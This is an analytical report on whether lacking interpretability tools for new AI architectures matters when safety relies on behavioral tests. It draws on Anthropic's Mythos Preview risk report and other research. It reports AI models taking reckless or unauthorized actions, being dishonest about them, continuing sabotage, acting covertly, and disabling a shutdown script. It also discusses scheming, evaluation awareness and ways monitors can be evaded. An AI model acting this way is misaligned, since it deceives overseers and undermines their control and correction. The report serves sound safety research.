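# Whether an interpretability lag matters if AI safety rests mainly on behavioral evaluation

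## What is an interpretability lag, and what counts as behavioral evidence?

An interpretability lag is the time between a new architecture's first use in frontier AI models and the development of methods, validated on that architecture, for understanding what happens inside those models. A neural network's architecture determines which computations it performs, in what order, and where information can travel between them. Developers change architectures to make models cheaper or more capable. They can test a new model immediately by giving it tasks, but learning to interpret its internal workings may take months or years.

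Suppose a developer has just trained a model of a new design. The model has passed its safety tests, staff have used it for some weeks without a serious incident, and nobody has a validated way to read its internals. Whether the developer should wait for one depends on what it would add to the existing evidence.

### Behavioral evaluation

Behavioral evaluation means judging a model by its outputs and actions, in tests or in monitored use, without reading its internal states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, formalizes this by treating the model as a function f from inputs to outputs. The evaluator studies the pairs (x, f(x)) for inputs x drawn from a finite test set. Any conclusion about inputs outside that set is an inference.

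Behavioral evidence comes from several kinds of activity. Capability tests set tasks with checkable answers in areas such as mathematics, coding, or skills that would help someone do harm. In red-teaming, people or programs try to provoke the conduct a model's developer has trained it to avoid. An alignment audit is a structured investigation for misaligned goals or conduct, usually before release. In an automated audit, a second AI model does most of the investigating by inventing scenarios, playing the other parts in them, and scoring the transcripts. Monitored internal use is closer to ordinary conditions, since the developer's staff use the model for real work while people or software check the logs for problems.

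These activities are fast and cheap compared with most work on internals, and they test a wide range of behavior. They are better at showing that a model has a capability than at showing that it lacks one. A model that writes a working exploit has shown that it can, but a model that fails to write one may still have the skill and not have used it. Barez and colleagues accordingly include proving that a capability is absent in their list of tasks for which behavioral tests are not enough.

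### Why chain of thought counts as behavior

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This report counts that text as behavioral evidence, along with the answers and actions that follow it, even though it feels like a view inside the model. The chain of thought is output, so a monitor can read it from the transcript alone, and training can shape it like any other text the model writes.

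It is an odd kind of behavioral evidence, though, because its value depends on how the network passes information. A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and each run of the network, called a forward pass, yields one token. During a pass, the input goes through a stack of layers, each of which computes on the results of the layer before it. In a transformer, the design behind most of today's AI assistants, later layers can send a result back to earlier layers only by writing a token that the model reads on the next pass. Reasoning with more dependent steps than the layers can carry out in one pass therefore has to go through the text.

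Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turn this argument into a measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is roughly the longest sequence of dependent computations a model can carry out without passing through something a human can read. Counting text tokens as readable, they calculate upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models of 4,490 elementary operations for the smallest model they analyze and 11,662 for the largest. The bounds are large because a single layer already contains many operations in sequence. Longer text barely raises the bounds. Doubling its length adds eight operations to the smaller one.

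Other designs loosen the constraint. With recurrent depth, for instance, the model runs the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token, so it can do more reasoning that never appears as text. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count even written tokens as a readable checkpoint only if the model started from training on human-understandable material, uses only tokens whose meanings it learned there, and has not been modified to use them as a code for some other kind of data.

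By design, that standard excludes the effects of ordinary later training, which can still garble the chain of thought. Low opaque depth means that long reasoning has to pass through text, but the text may not be clear or candid. Monitorability, the extent to which an observer can detect a model's relevant reasoning or conduct from its chain of thought and actions, depends on both whether the reasoning passes through text and how clear and candid that text is.

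### Reading the inside

Interpretability covers methods that read or alter a model's internal computations to learn what it represents and why it acts. These methods work on activations, which are the lists of numbers that the model computes during a forward pass, one list for each layer and token position. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as knowing enough about the mechanisms behind its decisions to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. Today's tools mostly fall short of this demanding standard and give only partial understanding. Four of them matter for the rest of the argument.

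A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labeled activations to detect some property, such as whether the model is processing a false statement. A high score shows that the information is present in the activations, though the model may never use it.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to approximate each activation h as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, so that h ≈ Dz, where D is the dictionary and most of the numbers in z are zero. Researchers label the entries after training by looking at the inputs that activate them.

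In activation steering, an experimenter strengthens or suppresses an internal representation and observes how the model's behavior changes. The simplest method replaces an activation vector h with h + αv, where v is a direction thought to represent, say, refusing a request, and α sets the strength. If the model then refuses more often, the direction has some causal influence on refusal.

The newest tools describe activations in words. An activation oracle, described in *Activation Oracles* (2025), is a language model that receives another model's activations and a question, then answers the question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which pairs a model that describes an activation with a second model that tries to rebuild the activation from the description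 alone.

It is easy to trust fluent descriptions more than the evidence so far supports. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which descriptions were matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet linear probes classified the same activations better than the describing model did. A description can identify an activation without giving the reader much information about it, as a serial number does for a car. This problem already exists with familiar transformers, before any change of architecture.

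### Where the lag comes from

All four tools must be fitted to a particular model. Barez and colleagues report that a probe or sparse autoencoder trained at one stage of a model's training works less well at another. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes how both halves of a natural language autoencoder start as copies of the model under study. Every new model therefore requires some refitting, even if its design is old. This takes computing and staff time but need not involve new science.

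A harder problem is that a new architecture may have no obvious place to apply the old tool. Transformer layers add their results to a shared running total called the residual stream, and much current interpretability work involves reading or changing it. Mamba and RWKV replace standard attention with a state that the model keeps updating. This raises questions that researchers did not have to answer for transformers, such as how the state stores information and how to trace a cause from one update to the next.

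Even a milder change can complicate an experiment. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each activation to a few of many small sub-networks. When an experimenter alters an activation in one layer, the router may select different sub-networks in later layers, making it hard to separate the effect of the alteration from the effect of the rerouting.

The lag will differ from tool to tool. Researchers have already adapted steering and some other methods to Mamba and RWKV, with varying success, so a change of architecture does not require starting over. Once a method runs, researchers still need to validate it. Even if a probe returns scores on the day a model finishes training, those scores mean little until someone has checked the probe against known cases. One common check is to build a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw, and see whether the method finds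 the flaw.

The transformer dates from 2017, and Barez and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders had been applied to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. Seven years is probably a poor forecast for the next architecture, since researchers spent much of that time inventing methods they now have. But the gap shows that a design can be widely used well before researchers have the tools to interpret it.

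The same survey uses "interpretability gap" more broadly, to mean the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. That gap exists for transformers today. The lag is only the extra delay that a change of architecture causes, and if the tools were of little use before the change, losing them for a year does little harm.

### What the tests may miss

The main worry about relying on behavior is that a model may have a hidden objective, a goal it pursues but does not reveal in ordinary testing. Scheming is the more specific case of behaving well under observation in order to pursue such an objective later. A model that favored one company's products too slightly for anyone to notice, both in tests and in use, would have a hidden objective but would not be scheming. A scheming model would stop favoring them whenever it thought someone was checking.

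To do that, the model would have to recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Sometimes a model states this recognition in its chain of thought (verbalized awareness), where a monitor can read it. Unverbalized awareness may not be detectable from the transcript alone. Evaluation awareness is not evidence of scheming by itself, since plenty of models could recognize a test and behave no differently, but it does make good behavior in a test harder to interpret.

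### When evidence is load-bearing

Developers collect far more evidence than they act on. A piece of evidence is load-bearing if some realistically possible result would have changed the decision.

The test concerns the results that were possible beforehand. A clean audit may change nothing, but it was still load-bearing if a bad result would have stopped the release. A striking chart of a model's internals is not load-bearing if the developer would have released the model regardless. Behavioral evidence can fail the test just as easily. For example, a benchmark on which every recent model scores near the maximum is unlikely to produce a surprising result.

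To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that its model has a dangerous hidden objective, and has a probe that raises an alarm for 90% of models with such an objective and 10% of models without one. An alarm would raise the estimate to nearly 16%, and a clean result would lower it to about 0.2%. The probe is load-bearing, whatever its result, if the developer would hold the release at any estimate above 10%, but not if the developer would still release at 16%.

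The 90% and 10% figures came from work on other models. If the probe is used on an architecture where nobody has validated it, the developer can no longer say how far an alarm should move the estimate. The developer might reasonably pause to investigate anyway, out of caution about the unknown error rate, but an impatient developer could cite the same unknown error rate as a reason to ignore the alarm.

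The answer also depends on the other evidence available. If red-teaming would have exposed the same flaw before release, even an accurate probe may add nothing to the release decision.

### Two claims that tend to merge

Arguments about the lag often conflate the descriptive claim that interpretability has rarely determined whether a model was released with the normative claim that a lag is therefore harmless. Readers can check the descriptive claim against developers' system cards, which record a model's tests at length, and their risk reports, such as Anthropic's on Claude Mythos Preview, which argue that a model's risk is acceptable.

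The inference from interpretability having decided few releases to a lag mattering little needs its own support. Interpretability might have decided few releases because behavioral evidence was good enough for those models, in which case the record is somewhat reassuring. But the methods might also have been immature, or nobody might have committed to acting on the findings. These explanations all fit the record but have different implications for the next model. The inference also assumes that behavioral evidence will be as good on the new architecture as it was on the old one, which may not be true of chain of thought. Conversely, a lag could matter little even if interpretability had decided a past release, because more behavioral testing could have led to the same decision.

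People who expect an interpretability lag to change little argue that developers base their decisions on how models behave in tests and in use, and that interpretability methods have mostly added supporting detail. In their view, a developer that went without these methods for a year would still have nearly all the evidence it would have acted on, and could put the effort into better tests and monitoring.

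Those who think a lag raises risk hold that an aligned model and a scheming one would both behave well under observation, so seeing more good behavior cannot settle which one the developer has. They think lacking interpretability methods is worst when the architecture is unfamiliar, because experience with older models is then a weaker guide and the chain of thought may reveal less.

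## How much have release decisions depended on interpretability?

Interpretability has so far played a small part in the release decisions that AI developers have publicly explained. It has made developers somewhat more confident in their conclusions about alignment, but Anthropic restricted access to its most capable model in April 2026 mainly because of the model's capabilities.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) shows how one developer weighs the two kinds of evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the report in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. The report assesses the risk that the model would misuse its access inside an organization without anyone asking it to, for example by falsifying safety research or planting a flaw in code for a later model to exploit. Anthropic rated the risk of serious harm as very low, but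 higher than for its earlier models.

### Would the model try, and would it succeed?

A model causes this sort of harm only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds. Anthropic assesses the two conditions separately and treats them as the two pillars of its estimate. As a formula, the idea is

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt),

although Anthropic expresses its confidence in words and does not put numbers on either factor.

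The case that Mythos Preview would not make an attempt begins with earlier models. Anthropic believes that Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessors were too poor at concealment to hide an objective while being used heavily. Since no warning signs appeared, it infers that its training process tends not to produce hidden objectives. It gives this argument less weight than it used to because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in capability than previous releases.

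Anthropic also examined the training itself for problems. Much of it was reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. Some tasks might reward a model for gaining power or resources, so Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview rate every task for that danger from 0 to 100. The rating process failed on 0.3% of tasks, which staff checked by hand, and no other task scored above 18. Using the model to rate its own training tasks is a little circular, but staff also reviewed every task that scored above 5.

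The most direct evidence came from an alignment audit and from monitored use by Anthropic's own staff. In both, Mythos Preview occasionally ignored its instructions and took reckless steps to finish a task when it hit a technical obstacle. Very rarely, it was also dishonest about what it had done or made its actions harder to notice. In Anthropic's monitoring, this occurred in fewer than one in 500,000 of the model's responses. If the behavior were equally rare in testing, a test of 5,000 responses would have at most about a 1% chance of including an example.

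For the second pillar, Anthropic relies on automated monitoring of internal use, human review of code and research, and computer security. Staff do not yet trust the model to do critical work unchecked, which also limits the damage it could do by quietly performing badly.

Tests of how well the model can act covertly matter to both pillars, because a model that cannot hide what it is doing will probably be caught by both audits and monitors. In one of these tests, SHADE-Arena, the model has to complete a side task alongside its assigned work without being caught. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long chains of thought, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. Anthropic considered the increase notable but the ability still low.

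This part of the case depends heavily on chain of thought. Anthropic argues that if the model leaves a subject out of its written reasoning, any thinking it does about that subject has to fit within a forward pass, which limits how sophisticated the thinking can be. Anthropic does not claim that the written reasoning is candid. In one test, it replaced the model's reasoning on math problems with a paraphrase. Performance did not drop, which suggests that the original wording contained no hidden code.

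A training error makes the evidence harder to interpret. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, the scoring code had access to the chain of thought, so training may have influenced what the model wrote there. Anthropic does not know whether the error had a significant effect.

Anthropic's assessment found no sign of a coherent hidden objective. This could mean that the model has no unknown dangerous tendencies, that it has some and deliberately hid them, or that it has some the assessment never brought out. Anthropic argues for the first explanation by elimination. It thinks deliberate hiding is unlikely because the covert-action tests suggest the model could not keep it up across so many settings. It also thinks the assessment probably did not miss much, because internal use gave the model real opportunities to misbehave.

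Both of those answers come from behavior. This is surprising for deliberate hiding, where one would most want to look inside the model.

### Where interpretability enters

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview has about 91 pages on alignment, and about 32 of them contain what Anthropic calls white-box analyses, which use internal methods. The topics include reckless actions, attempts to cover up wrongdoing, and unverbalized evaluation awareness. In the shorter risk report, findings from internal methods support the argument in two places.

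Anthropic concedes that a model could in principle have a hidden objective and avoid detection so cautiously that it did nothing noticeable for many months. A clean record in use would not rule this out. Anthropic's main answer is again that its earlier models were too poor at concealment to do this without slipping up. It adds that it is "further reassured by the limited amount" of white-box investigation it has done on recent models. It had already called the scenario very unlikely before citing this work, so the interpretability evidence adds only a little to the conclusion.

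Interpretability plays a larger role in the other area, evaluation awareness. Anthropic addresses this problem mainly by monitoring internal use, where staff give the model real work and there is no test for it to recognize. This evidence is limited because ordinary work may never put the model in a strange or extreme situation. Audits can, but they are easier to recognize as tests.

Anthropic uses activation steering to check whether a model behaves worse when it is less aware of being evaluated. Researchers suppressed the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness, then ran behavioral tests. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic takes this as some evidence against the possibility that the model behaves well only when it suspects a test.

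Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably reveal this kind of misalignment if the model had it. Earlier research gives the technique some general support, but nobody has shown that the results apply to Anthropic's setting. Anthropic also did not use steering in its most realistic audits, in which the model worked with real tools on isolated computers.

Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic discusses interpretability it would like to have. It suggests a rough measure of how consistently misaligned a model is, the share of possible inputs that would trigger misaligned computations, but acknowledges that measuring this would take "perfect interpretability." It also expects progress in comparing the internals of different models and tracing a model's behavior to its training data to make it harder for one model to corrupt the training of the next, but it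 considers such future safeguards only a weak reason for reassurance.

### What if the internal evidence were missing?

If Anthropic had been unable to do any of this interpretability work, as might happen with a new architecture, the case for monitoring and security would not change, since none of the evidence Anthropic gives for it comes from the model's internals. The case that the model could not conceal a hidden objective would also hold, because it depends on the covert-action tests. The argument from earlier models would lose one reassuring sentence.

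Anthropic's response to evaluation awareness would be weakened more. Anthropic could still see from internal use how the model behaves in everyday work, but it would have less reason to trust its audits of extreme or adversarial situations. It could make those audits more realistic or admit to more uncertainty about them.

The overall rating would probably have remained very low. Anthropic describes internal use as its main protection against being misled by evaluation awareness, and most of the harms it considers would arise there. Its conclusions look less secure for two of those harms, the corruption of a future model's training data and the launch of a persistent, unauthorized copy of the model inside the company. For both, the reason for reassurance that Anthropic rates most highly concerns what the model is inclined to do, so the conclusions would have less other support if the alignment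 evidence became less reliable.

Still, interpretability played some part in Anthropic's reasoning, through steering. Anthropic writes that internal use and steering together are sufficient to keep the risk from evaluation awareness low, but it does not claim this for internal use alone. In its overall assessment of alignment, it also cites the steering results as one of two reasons for thinking that evaluation awareness had not seriously misled it.

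Removing evidence is also a weaker test than imagining that it had come out badly. If suppressing evaluation awareness had made the model much more deceptive, one of Anthropic's stated reasons for trusting its audits would have become a reason to distrust them. Anthropic very likely would not have published the same assessment without investigating first. So the steering experiment could realistically have changed a conclusion, even though its actual result changed little.

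It is less clear whether interpretability could have changed a decision. In the risk report, Anthropic does not name a steering result that would have led it to restrict internal use. That omission and Anthropic's caveats about the method suggest the less reassuring explanations for interpretability's small role: the technique was immature, and Anthropic had not publicly committed to acting on a particular finding.

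Behavioral evidence did not always change much either. An outside partner gave an early version of Mythos Preview a partly completed AI research project in which someone had begun to undermine the work in small ways. The model was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue undermining it. Anthropic considered the result material but did not think it applied directly to its main concerns, because the testers had written the earlier bad behavior. An audit also missed a model organism in the most recent of four exercises, which Anthropic regarded as consistent with its existing view of the limits of audits.

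### The decisions about Mythos Preview

The risk report is mostly about Anthropic's own use of the model, so it bears most directly on the decision to start using it. Anthropic made an early version available to its staff on February 24, six weeks before it published the report. Anthropic says it was worried enough about the model's capabilities to hold a 24-hour alignment review first, something it had never done before. The model passed the review, which was meant to make sure it would not damage internal systems.

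This review could presumably have delayed internal use, so the decision to deploy internally may have depended on it. But the review was not very sensitive. Early versions of the model later took the reckless actions described above, and Anthropic subsequently acknowledged that it had not known how much risk the model posed when it was first deployed internally.

Anthropic learned about the problem largely from using the model internally. The most concerning behavior appeared during complex internal tasks, not in its test suite. In response, Anthropic added training tasks that penalized the model for giving itself extra access or taking destructive shortcuts. All the severe incidents it observed involved versions of the model that predated what proved to be some of its most effective training changes. Evidence from internal use had the clearest practical effect of any in the report, because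 Anthropic changed the model in response to it.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from public release because the model could find and exploit previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It gave access only to a limited group of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work, and did not attribute the restriction to its alignment findings. Even completely reassuring interpretability results would not have resolved the main concern, which was what people might do with the model.

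Anthropic also noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for handling catastrophic risks, had not required the restriction. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last full risk report, the policy requires it to publish a discussion of how the new model's capabilities and tendencies affect the earlier analysis. The policy lets Anthropic choose the evidence, so a purely behavioral argument could satisfy this requirement if Anthropic could make one.

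### Later Claude models

The pattern continued when Anthropic made models of this class generally available. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply that Anthropic had such models in February but waited until June, when it had stronger cybersecurity safeguards. He presented the delay as a costly safety decision. The reply, which the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in full, did not mention interpretability as a reason for the delay.

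The June release consisted of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one underlying model. Anthropic (2026) said it split the release because of the model's powerful capabilities, and it rated the model's alignment risk as very low. In its summary of the alignment tests, Anthropic compared the models by their behavior and found Mythos 5 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview, and ahead of all other earlier Claude models.

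Access to both configurations then stopped on June 12 after a US government export-control directive, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a page about the system card by the software vendor Bike4Mind. This was the most abrupt restriction of any Claude model that year.

In a new risk report in August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In its next system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explained that recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it more uncertain.

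The clearest change in Anthropic's alignment rating during 2026 came from what its models had done. Anthropic still released Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. The incidents changed the stated level of risk, but not enough for Anthropic to hold back the model. Behavioral evidence can change a conclusion without changing the release decision, as the steering results might have done.

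The August report also disclosed a model, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic does not plan to release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that the model may be too capable or dangerous to release, or may simply be specialized for internal work. Neither explanation points to an interpretability finding.

Anthropic presented its alignment argument for Claude Mythos 5.2 as a list of changes to the previous one. As Mowshowitz describes the system card, the model was better at acting covertly, which weakened parts of the argument. Anthropic kept its rating at low because it believed it had more support for the affected conclusions than it needed.

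That reasoning also applies to an interpretability lag. If a conclusion rests on several independent reasons, any one of which would be enough, losing interpretability does no immediate harm. But the same is true of each of the other reasons, and a developer that keeps removing them will eventually remove one it needed. Mowshowitz worries that describing only the changes makes this mistake easier, because each loss looks small. He still agrees, for now, that the models' worrying behavior has not become serious enough to overturn the argument.

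Interpretability could matter more as this margin shrinks. Anthropic's case that its models are not deliberately hiding objectives rests largely on their being bad at it, and successive models have become better. If covert ability rises far enough, Anthropic will need another reason to believe that a well-behaved model is not hiding an objective. Internal methods could provide one, but they would have to work better than Anthropic could show in April.

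### Outside reviews of Anthropic's reasoning

An outside reviewer can help show whether a developer's conclusion depends on a weak step. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In March 2026, it published reviews of two versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy (METR, 2026).

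METR has sometimes had access to much more information than the public. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned a different part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the reviewers drew on five passages that Anthropic had redacted. They also had a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Such access matters for judging which evidence a decision depended on, because a public report may leave out the details that persuaded the decision-makers.

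METR examined Anthropic's approach again in autumn 2026. In Mowshowitz's one-line summary, it questioned the risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. A reviewer may find an argument poorly constructed and still accept its conclusion because of other evidence. Evidence that looks essential in a risk report, whether from steering or behavioral tests, may therefore not be what convinces an informed reader.

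### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other companies besides Anthropic also have to judge models that they build and use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered misalignment risks from their internal AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with some independence. However, the companies' own frameworks approach the problem in different ways.

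The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines its main thresholds by what a model can do in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in improving AI itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Behavioral tests are the natural way to check these thresholds. OpenAI could apply the thresholds without interpretability tools, although lacking them could make it harder to tell whether a model was deliberately underperforming.

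The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dealt with deception more directly. It included levels for a model's ability to reason about undermining human control. The first safeguard it proposed was an automated monitor that reads the model's explicit reasoning, such as its chain of thought. DeepMind recognized that this would no longer be enough if models learned to reason effectively in ways people could not monitor, and it described further safeguards as a matter for research.

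A monitor of this kind could keep working during an interpretability lag, but only if the new architecture still required the model to put its important reasoning into text. If the architecture made internal methods unavailable and also moved reasoning out of the text, it would weaken the monitor when DeepMind most needed an alternative to those methods.

A developer could also stop a release because of alignment evidence that doesn't depend on interpretability. For example, it might find in internal tests that the model repeatedly took actions it was not authorized to take.

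Such a case would differ from the restriction on Mythos Preview, where the main concern was the model's skill at cybersecurity. Here the concern would be alignment, specifically whether the model respected limits on its actions. Behavioral evidence could answer that question. The developer might also examine the model's internals, but if the model overstepped its authority, that alone would be reason enough not to release it, even if the developer didn't know why it had done so.

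## Why might a lag change little?

A developer that can reject a model for its behavior, without knowing what caused it, may doubt that lacking interpretability tools would matter much. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had already raised this doubt in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), which rejected most of a list of twenty ways interpretability research might make AI safer. His general objection was that whatever people hope to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it.

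Segerie most strongly criticized the hope of auditing a model for deception. One plan was to list every feature in a network, meaning every concept its activations represent, and check for dangerous ones. He thought this was doomed because a feature is not dangerous on its own. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that merely recognizes guns. He also quoted the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who pointed out that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when someone looks inside it, just as a factory cleaning robot doesn't need a plan for the jungle. Segerie expected that if a lab ever announced it had discovered deception in a language model, ordinary prompting would have found it.

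The case that a lag matters little has since gained more evidence and an argument about institutions that depends little on the quality of the tools.

### The record so far

The simplest argument is that a developer loses very little by going without internal evidence for a year if that evidence has not decided releases. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, interpretability researchers Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that people often see their field as having little practical effect, including on deployment decisions. They partly blame incentives, since researchers can publish a new method without showing that anyone can use it. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable.

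This argument relies on a record that covers one family of architectures, and models with limited ability to hide their aims. That record is weak evidence about a model that has a new design and can hide its aims.

In one case, behavioral tests also failed and an internal method partly repaired them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misalignment had dropped to 0%, but only because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers used activation steering to reduce that recognition, misaligned behavior reappeared at a rate of roughly 8%. Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, so he was judging a competitor's work.

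Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 anyway, so this case doesn't contradict the claim about decisions. But some of the behavioral evidence in the record needed support from internal methods. Without them, Anthropic would have had no quick way to check its suspicion about why the model got a perfect score.

### The surgeon's license

Someone could expect interpretability to become very good and still think that deployment should not wait for it. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) reach this position in *The Open-Box Fallacy* by asking how societies authorize human experts. A surgeon can operate without anyone having a theory of her cognition. She has passed exams and practiced under supervision, and her license covers a defined role. Others monitor her results, patients can sue her, and a board can withdraw her license. The exams may test whether she understands a disease, but the board approves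 her performance under these constraints, not the neural process behind each decision.

Konrad and colleagues do think internal evidence is relevant to deployment, a view they call the open-box principle. The fallacy, in their view, is treating this evidence as the decisive condition. They consider internal evidence unnecessary where someone can check the outputs independently, and insufficient where nobody monitors the system or can withdraw it.

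They also want models to be authorized for particular uses rather than in general, because a model's abilities vary so much between similar tasks. They cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex managerial problem correctly.

In place of an interpretability requirement, they propose a standard called Verification Coverage, which has six components.

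| Component | What it asks | Suggested evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Domain Coverage | How much real use falls within the authorized purpose? | Share of queries inside the declared scope |
| Verifier Strength | Can someone check the outputs, and do the checks hold up as the model nears the checker's ability? | A check for each output, and evaluators' accuracy at different capability gaps |
| Monitoring Maturity | Would anyone notice failures or drift after release? | A statistically valid surveillance plan |
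| Accountability Clarity | Who answers for the deployment? | A named party in the deployment record |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | A documented appeal route, with response times and outcomes |
| Revocation Readiness | What would make someone restrict or withdraw the system? | Thresholds set in advance and a named decision-maker |

For a deployment d, each component i receives a score vᵢ(d) of 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 if it is not. The overall result is the lowest of the six:

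VC_min(d) = min(v₁(d), …, v₆(d)).

A single zero is therefore enough to withhold authorization. Konrad and colleagues reject deciding by weighted average because excellent test results could then make up for a missing appeal process. A full score only allows the responsible institution to consider the deployment. Many existing products would fall short. A 2024 review looked at 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration and found a prospective study for monitoring after release in the documents of only 62.

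None of the six components directly requires evidence from inside the model, so a developer could meet all six during an interpretability lag. A developer with a complete account of its model's internals would still fail if it had no plan for withdrawing the model.

This is a good argument about the uses that Konrad and colleagues discuss, which include medicine, credit, hiring, vehicles and criminal justice. Each use has a fairly clear boundary, and people can often learn from individual failures. Scheming is most worrying where neither is true, such as when a model writes code throughout a company, including code for training its successor. It is hard to say which use a board would be licensing there, and the board may revoke the license too late.

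The comparison to a surgeon is also less helpful when the doubt is about motives. A medical board can assume that a surgeon has broadly human aims, so its exams mostly have to establish skill. The developer of a new model may be unsure about both its aims and its skill. Every copy of the model can also share the same hidden objective, whereas a surgeon's bad intentions are limited to that surgeon.

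Konrad and colleagues concede part of this. They cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at distinguishing test transcripts from real ones and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They accept that a model's recognizing a test can compromise the people and tests meant to verify it. They propose a wider range of independent evaluators, but this helps less if the model can recognize all of them. They also call internal inspection "plausibly the most direct signal" of deceptive objectives.

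They still refuse to make it a universal requirement, partly because understanding a problem may not be enough to fix it. They cite a clinical study in which researchers could detect a hazard in a model's internal representations much better than the model's output reflected it, with a gap of 53 points. But a developer that detects a hidden objective can withhold the model from release without knowing how to remove the objective.

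### Tools too unreliable to miss

Nanda, who studies model internals for a living, makes a more technical case. He argued in 2025 that current lines of research, whether on internals or behavior, would not produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems. He had once believed that interpretability could, because a clever model might fake its behavior but faking its thoughts would be much harder. He came to think that he had been holding behavioral methods to a standard that interpretability could not meet either.

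The main difficulty he raises is proving a negative. Interpretability tools make errors and miss things, and researchers have no known correct answers to check their results against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases alongside tidier mechanisms. If researchers look for deceptive reasoning and find none, it may be absent or they may have missed it, and even understanding 99% of the model might not be enough to tell which. A capable model might even learn to arrange its computations so that known tools could not read them.

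Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it is safe. An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an internal search finds 30% of such objectives without ever raising a false alarm. Finding one would settle the matter, but a clean search would lower the estimate only from 2% to about 1.4%. A developer that lost this tool would therefore lose very little reassurance, but it would also lose a 0.6% chance of discovering something terrible before release, which is perhaps a significant loss.

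Practical results have encouraged this pessimism, especially results on sparse autoencoders, which the field worked on heavily. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on them. It expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't. In a public conversation in March 2025, *White-box Methods for AI Control*, Nanda said that prompting had solved the last two problems his team tried. He warned against preferring internal methods because they feel safer, since researchers can test whether they are safer.

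His team had a similar experience studying why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Internal methods were expensive to use on such a large model, so the researchers began by reading its chain of thought. The model seemed confused about whether to finish its math problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, and they saw no need to use internal methods.

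Other comparisons also favor simpler methods over sparse autoencoders, with some caveats. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies. In one, researchers steered a Llama model toward answering in a chosen language. Steering with a direction computed by subtracting average activations scored 84.5 on a measure that combined the right language with a relevant answer, while the equivalent method using sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two versions acted on different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap. The survey also reports that an apparent advantage for sparse autoencoders in classification shrank once researchers compared them with better-designed ordinary probes. However, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

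A steering direction and a linear probe both require access to activations, so when they outperform a sparse autoencoder, one internal method has outperformed another. These results are no evidence that a developer could do without internal methods. They may mean that the lag will be shorter than it looks, if the simple tools are the useful ones and are also quicker to adapt.

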